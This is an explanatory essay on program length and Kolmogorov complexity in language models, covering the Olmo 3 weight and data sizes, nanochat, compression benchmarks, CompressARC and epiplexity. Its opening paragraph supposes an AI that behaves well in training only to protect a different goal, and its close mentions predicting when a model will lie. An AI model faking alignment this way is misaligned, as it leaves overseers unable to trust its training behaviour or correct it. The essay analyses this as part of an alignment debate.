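This doesn't work for an AI that behaves well during training only to protect a different goal, because its behaviour fits the data whatever that goal is. Suppose the goal we want has a 30-bit pointer, and there are 2^40 of these other goals, each with a 45-bit pointer. The other goals have a total weight of 2^40 · 2^−45 = 2^−5, compared with 2^−30 for the goal we want. Together they would outweigh it by a factor of 2^25, or about 33 million, even though each of their pointers is longer.

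These numbers are made up. The argument also assumes that training picks goals roughly in proportion to 2^−length, and that it often produces AIs with long-term goals worth protecting. Nobody in the discussion established either assumption. Another commenter asked how anyone could know that a language model only predicts human preferences and doesn't share them. This was a good challenge, since knowing what GPT-4 was trained to do doesn't tell us how it represents goals. But the same uncertainty makes it hard to conclude from good behaviour that a model has the right goal.

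Researchers have begun to measure some of the lengths in real models. *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (2026) defines the complexity of a task as the length of the shortest program that reaches a given level of performance. In its experiments on mathematical reasoning, translation and following instructions, the programs could use a language model, and the model's length was not counted. Programs of a few kilobytes were enough for strong results.

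Initial training on large amounts of data made strong performance possible, but often only with programs megabytes or even gigabytes long. Further training of the kind that turns a model into a useful assistant cut the length to less than a kilobyte, perhaps partly because it stores the necessary information in the model, so the program no longer has to supply it.

Following instructions is the closest of the three tasks to what Barnett had in mind, and a kilobyte is far shorter than any estimate for a full list of human values. This supports his view that a good enough model makes helpful behaviour easy to specify. But a kilobyte is 8,000 bits, enough to specify a huge number of other goals, and the experiments measured performance rather than motives. A closer test of Yudkowsky's concern would compare the shortest program that makes a model pursue a good goal with the shortest one that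 makes it pursue a bad goal while passing the same tests.

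## What do trained neural networks show about program length?

The kilobyte programs in those experiments didn't include the language model they ran on. The model's length could be anywhere from a few million bits to tens of trillions, depending on whether we count the code that trains it, its trained weights or the text it learns from.

### Code, weights and data

The Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), a non-profit research organisation, publishes language models along with everything that went into them. Ai2's *Model Card for Olmo 3 32B* describes a model with 32 billion weights, or 512 billion bits at 16 bits per weight. Its training text contains 5.8 trillion tokens, 5.5 trillion of them used in the main stage of training. For the web pages in an earlier collection, Ai2 lists 4,197 GB of compressed files containing about 2.4 trillion tokens, or 14 bits per token. At that rate, Olmo 3's training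 text would come to about 80 trillion bits when compressed.

The code is far shorter. In October 2025 Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, published nanochat, a program that covers every step from raw text to a working chatbot. Willison (2025), in *nanochat*, puts it at around 8,000 lines, which is about 2.6 million bits at 40 characters a line. Four hours of training costs about $100 and produces a model that can hold a conversation. Twelve hours produces one slightly better than GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 model.

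| What we count | Example | Length |
|---|---|---|
| Training code | nanochat | 2.6 million bits |
| Weights | Olmo 3 32B | 512 billion bits |
| Training data, compressed | Olmo 3 32B | about 80 trillion bits |

Olmo's own code has to coordinate many more chips than nanochat does. But even if it were a hundred times as long as nanochat, it would be only about a two-thousandth of the length of the weights. These figures leave out Python and standard neural network software, which are much longer than nanochat. We can treat both as part of the reference machine because they work equally well for other networks.

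The length of the weights depends heavily on a few settings in the code. Olmo 3 also comes in a version with 7 billion weights, which has 32 layers instead of 64 and smaller values for a few other settings. Switching to the larger version hardly changes the code but adds 400 billion bits of weights. The smallest model in Ai2's *Introducing Olmicro*, from November 2026, has 275 million weights, or 4.4 billion bits.

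Anyone who runs the same code on the same data with the same random seed should get the same weights. The seed is a short number from which the code generates the network's random starting weights and the order of the training text. If W is the finished set of weights, then

K(W) ≤ code + data + seed + c.

The program must also fix the order in which the chips add numbers, because a different order can change the rounding. In principle, anyone could try this with Olmo 3, since Ai2 (2025) has released the whole dataset.

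This limit is correct but very loose, because the data is about 160 times as long as the weights. It would be shorter just to write the weights out. The conditional version is more informative:

K(W | data) ≤ code + seed + c.

Someone who already has the training text needs only a few million more bits to produce the weights, along with a huge amount of computation, which Kolmogorov complexity does not count. Training takes about six arithmetic operations per weight per token, or around 10^24 operations for Olmo 3 32B.

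### The model plus what it fails to predict

Two-part description length is a way to decide whether a longer model is worth its extra bits. It adds the length of a model M to the length of the data D for someone who already has the model:

L(M) + L(D | M).

For example, each puzzle in ARC, the test that grew out of Chollet's work, shows a few pairs of coloured grids, and the solver has to find the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second. In *MADIL* (2025), a program that uses description length to solve these puzzles, a grid without any known pattern takes log₂ 10 ≈ 3.3 bits per cell, because there are ten colours. Such a 10-by-10 grid therefore takes 332 bits, plus a few for its height and width.

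*First Steps of an Approach to the ARC Challenge* (2021) gives the lengths for one puzzle before and after the paper's program finds the rule. Each example counts ten times, so the length a longer model saves in describing the examples more easily outweighs the length it adds.

| | Model | Data given the model | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before finding the rule | 17.9 bits | 12,359.0 bits | 12,376.9 bits |
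| After finding the rule | 127.4 bits | 1,711.3 bits | 1,838.7 bits |

The better model takes 110 extra bits but saves more than 10,000. It needs no bits for the second grid of each pair, because it can compute that grid from the first. The remaining 1,711 bits describe details of the first grids.

With a language model, the compressed length of the data depends on how well the model predicts it. In *Language Modeling Is Compression*, Delétang, Ruoss and colleagues (2023) use the word AIXI to explain how to turn predictions into a compressed file. Their model gives the first letter, A, a probability of 0.45, so A gets the stretch from 0 to 0.45 on a line from 0 to 1. The model then gives I a probability of 0.6, so I gets 60% of that stretch, from 0.09 to 0.36. Each further letter narrows the stretch again, and the final width is the probability the model gave to the whole word.

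The compressed file only has to contain a number inside the final stretch, and here that number takes seven binary digits. Someone with the same model can repeat the steps and recover the word. This method is called arithmetic coding. Good predictions leave a wide stretch, so it takes few digits to specify a number inside it. A text to which the model gives probability p takes about −log₂ p bits.

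Developers train language models to minimize this number. Training therefore shortens the second part of the description, the data given the model. It doesn't shorten the first part if we write the model as a list of weights, because the number of weights stays the same.

### Language models as compressors

Delétang and colleagues used Chinchilla, a DeepMind language model with 70 billion weights, to compress a gigabyte each of Wikipedia, greyscale pieces of photographs and recorded speech. They compared it with ordinary compression programs and with small networks they trained on a tenth of the Wikipedia text. The table gives each compressed file's size as a percentage of the original.

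| Compressor | Wikipedia | Photographs | Speech | Wikipedia, counting the weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gzip | 32.3% | 70.7% | 36.4% | 32.3% |
| Network with 3.2 million weights | 17.0% | 215.8% | 228.2% | 17.7% |
| Chinchilla | 8.3% | 48.0% | 21.0% | 14,008.3% |

Chinchilla also beat the image format PNG, which compressed the images to 58.5% of their original size, and the audio format FLAC, which compressed the recordings to 30.3%. Chinchilla was trained on text, and Delétang and colleagues thought it unlikely that this text contained encoded images or recordings. They concluded that the model picks up the patterns in a new kind of data as it reads. The small network, trained only on Wikipedia, more than doubled the size of the other files.

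Chinchilla is a terrible compressor for a gigabyte of text if we count its weights, which take up 140 GB. It saves 24 bytes more than gzip on every 100 bytes of Wikipedia, so it would have to compress about 580 GB of similar text before the savings matched the size of its weights. Delétang and colleagues found that every dataset has a best model size, beyond which extra weights add more bytes than they save.

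Compressing the weights barely helps. gzip shrank the 38 million weights of one network to only 92% of their original size. A better method is to send the training code instead of the weights. The sender and the receiver start with the same random network. The sender uses it to compress the next piece of text, the receiver decodes the piece, and both then train their networks on it. At the end, the receiver has both the text and the trained weights.

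This method, called prequential coding, also gives an estimate of how much a network has learned. Suppose a network trains on 3,000 tokens (the numbers here are made up). The first thousand take 10 bits each to encode, the next thousand 6 and the last thousand 4, for a total of 20,000 bits. The finished network could compress all 3,000 tokens at 4 bits each, or 12,000 bits. The difference of 8,000 bits is an estimate of the information in the weights, however many weights there are.

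Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, note that the prequential estimate is only a heuristic, because subtracting one upper limit from another doesn't give an upper limit. They also use a stricter method, in which a "student" network learns from text that a "teacher" network generates. The code records only the information the student needs, given its own predictions, to reproduce the teacher's text. This gives a real upper limit on the student's program length, usually several times lower than the prequential estimate.

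### Do better compressors score higher on tests?

In *Compression Represents Intelligence Linearly*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) compared 31 language models on 12 tests of knowledge, coding and mathematics. For each field, they also measured how many bits per character each model needed to compress about 100 million characters of text, such as Python code from GitHub for coding. The text was recent, so the models were unlikely to have seen it in training. The correlation between bits per character and average test score was about −0.95 in each field, so models that needed fewer bits tended to score higher.

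Huang and colleagues called this relationship a "universal principle", which is too strong a claim to base on 31 models trained in much the same way. More data and computing power can improve both compression and test scores, so the correlation doesn't show that one causes the other. They also tested only models that had been through just the first stage of training, because later training prepares a model for conversations and makes it worse at predicting ordinary text.

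The result is also not evidence for short programs, because Huang and colleagues compared only the second part of the two-part description. They left out the length of the weights because, they argued, it becomes negligible once a model compresses enough text. *Uncheatable Eval* (2026) tested 80 models on newly published text and found that larger models compress better, so a comparison that leaves out the weights tends to favor the longest programs.

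Later work has refined the comparison. *Information Capacity* (2025) measures compression relative to the computation a model uses, and finds similar scores for models of different sizes within a series. *Is Compression Really Linear with Code Intelligence?* (2025) objects that earlier studies treated code like any other text, although it has strict rules and no ambiguity.

*Uncheatable Eval* also provides some evidence about whether compression measures a single ability. Across models, scores on five kinds of text are strongly correlated (0.80 to 0.97). But after subtracting what each model's overall score predicts, doing unusually well on scientific papers still correlates with doing unusually well on code (0.84), while code and news are almost uncorrelated (−0.02). So the models differ in particular strengths as well as in overall ability.

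### Searching for short programs

Two projects from 2025 tried to use short programs directly. *ARC-AGI Without Pretraining* (Liao and Gu, 2025) introduces CompressARC, a network with only 76,000 weights. For each puzzle, it starts from random weights and trains for about 20 minutes on that puzzle alone, without the answer.

CompressARC looks for a short program that prints the whole puzzle. The program generates random numbers, uses the network to turn them into probabilities for the colour of each cell, and picks colours at random according to those probabilities. Two seeds control the random choices so that the program prints the correct grids. If the network gives the right colours a high probability, the seeds can be short. Training adjusts the network to shorten the seeds. Finding the actual seeds would take too long, so training uses a formula for their expected length.

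The program may print anything in place of the missing answer. If the network has captured the puzzle's rule, the grid it prints there is likely to be right. CompressARC solved 20% of the evaluation puzzles. An ordinary image-processing network trained only on the examples in each puzzle solved 0.75%. Systems built on large language models had reached 87.5%, and a brute-force search through possible rules had solved 40% of a different set.

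This is impressive for a system with so little data, but it isn't a pure test of program length. Liao and Gu count only the seeds, arguing that these make up most of the program. But at 16 bits each, the 76,000 weights take 1.2 million bits, while a puzzle with eight 10-by-10 grids takes fewer than 3,000. Unless the weights can be stored in far fewer bits, the full program is much longer than the puzzle.

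Liao and Gu also designed the network specifically for ARC. It treats rotated, reflected and recoloured puzzles alike, and has operations for shifting objects by one cell and extending patterns across a grid. In Chollet's terms, the system has strong priors. We therefore can't tell from the comparison with the ordinary network how much of the success came from compression and how much from these priors.

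Yoran, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *The KoLMogorov Test*, asked language models to write the shortest program that prints a given sequence. One of their examples has 74 numbers, including a run that goes up in threes from 110 to 170. Written out, the sequence takes 592 bits. Compressing it with a language model's predictions reduces it to 416 bits, and a program that describes the runs takes 320.

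They tested models from 2024 on 128-byte pieces of text, speech and human DNA, and on artificial sequences generated by short programs. GPT-4o wrote a correct program for 54% of the text, 50% of the DNA and 45% of the artificial sequences. But in a sample of correct programs for real data, more than 95% spelled the sequence out in some way. On average, the correct programs were longer than gzip's compressed files.

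The team also trained a model with 8 billion weights on a million artificial sequences and their programs. It solved 92.5% of new artificial sequences, with programs little more than half the length of a gzip file, but it almost never succeeded on real data.

We can't judge current models by these scores, because models have improved enormously since 2024. The test still illustrates why predicting text differs from finding a short program for it. Chinchilla can compress a sentence using all it learned about English in training, but a program in this test can't use a language model, so it must contain the sentence's details itself. The shortest Python program that prints a typical 128-byte sentence may not be much shorter than the sentence.

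### What a network learns when time is limited

AlphaZero's trained network has a low Kolmogorov complexity, but it takes megabytes to store and plays chess better than any human. Finzi and colleagues argue that a useful measure of what it has learned must account for computing time.

They consider all programs P that can calculate the probability of the data X within a time limit T. The best one, P*, has the shortest two-part description:

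P* = arg min { |P| + average of −log₂ P(X) }.

The length of P* is the data's "epiplexity", the amount of structure that an observer with this much time would learn. The second term for P* is the data's time-bounded entropy, the amount that still looks random to that observer. Coin tosses have almost no epiplexity, because the best program just gives every sequence the same probability. The pattern 010101… also has almost none, because a very short program predicts it perfectly.

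An experiment with cellular automata shows how much this differs from the length of the program behind the data. Each automaton is a row of 64 cells, each 0 or 1. At every step, a cell's new value depends only on its own value and those of its two neighbours. There are 256 possible rules, so 8 bits can specify one. Finzi and colleagues trained language models to take the starting row and predict the row 48 steps later.

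| Rule | What happened in training | Epiplexity | Time-bounded entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | The model quickly learned to predict perfectly | Low | Low |
| 30 | The model made no progress | Low | High |
| 54 | The model kept improving with more computation | High | Medium |

The three rules are equally long, but only the third led the model to learn a lot. The model could have predicted the row by applying the rule 48 times, but it didn't have enough time, so it had to learn shortcuts. Rule 54 produces "gliders", small patterns that move along the row and collide, and a model that has learned how they behave can predict much of the result.

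In another experiment with rule 54, some models could write out the intermediate steps. With little computing power, these models did worse than those that predicted the final row directly. Above a certain amount of computing power, they suddenly did better and their estimated program length fell sharply, probably because they had learned to apply the rule step by step. Until then, a long learned program had made up for a lack of computing time, which is the same trade-off that Salamon's k(x, y) describes. Finzi and colleagues expect such a drop to be rare with natural data, where more computing power usually lets a model find more structure.

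Measurements of epiplexity in natural data may help explain why language models are so versatile. Text had the highest epiplexity, followed by records of chess games, and images had the lowest. More than 99% of the information in the images was effectively random for the networks.

The order of the data also affects how much structure a network learns. Finzi and colleagues trained some networks on chess games with the moves first and the final position last, and others with the final position first. Games in the second order are harder to predict because the network has to infer moves that could have led to the final position. The networks trained on them learned more structure. They were later much better than the others at judging which side was ahead, and about as good at chess puzzles. But epiplexity measures only the amount of structure, and that structure may be useless for a particular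 task.

### Is this the master trick?

Salamon and colleagues didn't know in 2010 whether general learning algorithms could run on realistic hardware and still be simple. Language models are good evidence that they can, at least when given huge amounts of suitable data and computation. A few million bits of training code can produce a system that writes programs, solves mathematical problems and discusses almost any subject.

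Much of a trained model's ability comes from its data, because people wrote most of it and carefully selected the rest. For one late stage of Olmo 3's training, the developers repeatedly tested different sources and combined the best into a mix of 100 billion tokens. According to *Olmo 3* (2025), a tenth of the mix was code from a single collection, and the mix also included artificial examples of reasoning about code. This work adds nothing to the length of the training code, but without it the same code would produce a worse model. A program that had to learn from cameras and microphones alone might need to be longer.

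None of this confirms the idea that a single "master trick" separates humans from chimpanzees. The same training code can produce a weak model or a much stronger one, depending on how much data and computation it uses. This fits Hanson's view, that a mind's power comes mainly from its content, at least as well as it fits Yudkowsky's emphasis on design. Even 8,000 lines have room for many separate ideas, and nanochat includes different methods for splitting text into tokens, predicting the next token and learning from conversations. A brain may also learn very differently from a neural network.

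Short code doesn't make the trained network easy to understand either. A programmer could read nanochat in a few days. Reading Olmo 3's 32 billion weights at one per second would take about 1,000 years, and the reader still wouldn't know what they do together. Knowing the code and the data doesn't solve this problem, just as we can't tell from the 8 bits of rule 54 which gliders a network has learned to recognise.

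A shorter description of the weights would help only if people could use it to predict the behavior they care about. *Why We Care About Understanding* (2026) argues that even a zip program responds to some of the structure in a text, but that "compression alone underdetermines what is understood". Someone who wants to know whether a model will lie, for example, needs a description from which they can predict when it will lie. The training code is a very short description of the model for anyone who has the data, but the only known way to get such predictions from it is to train the model and test it.
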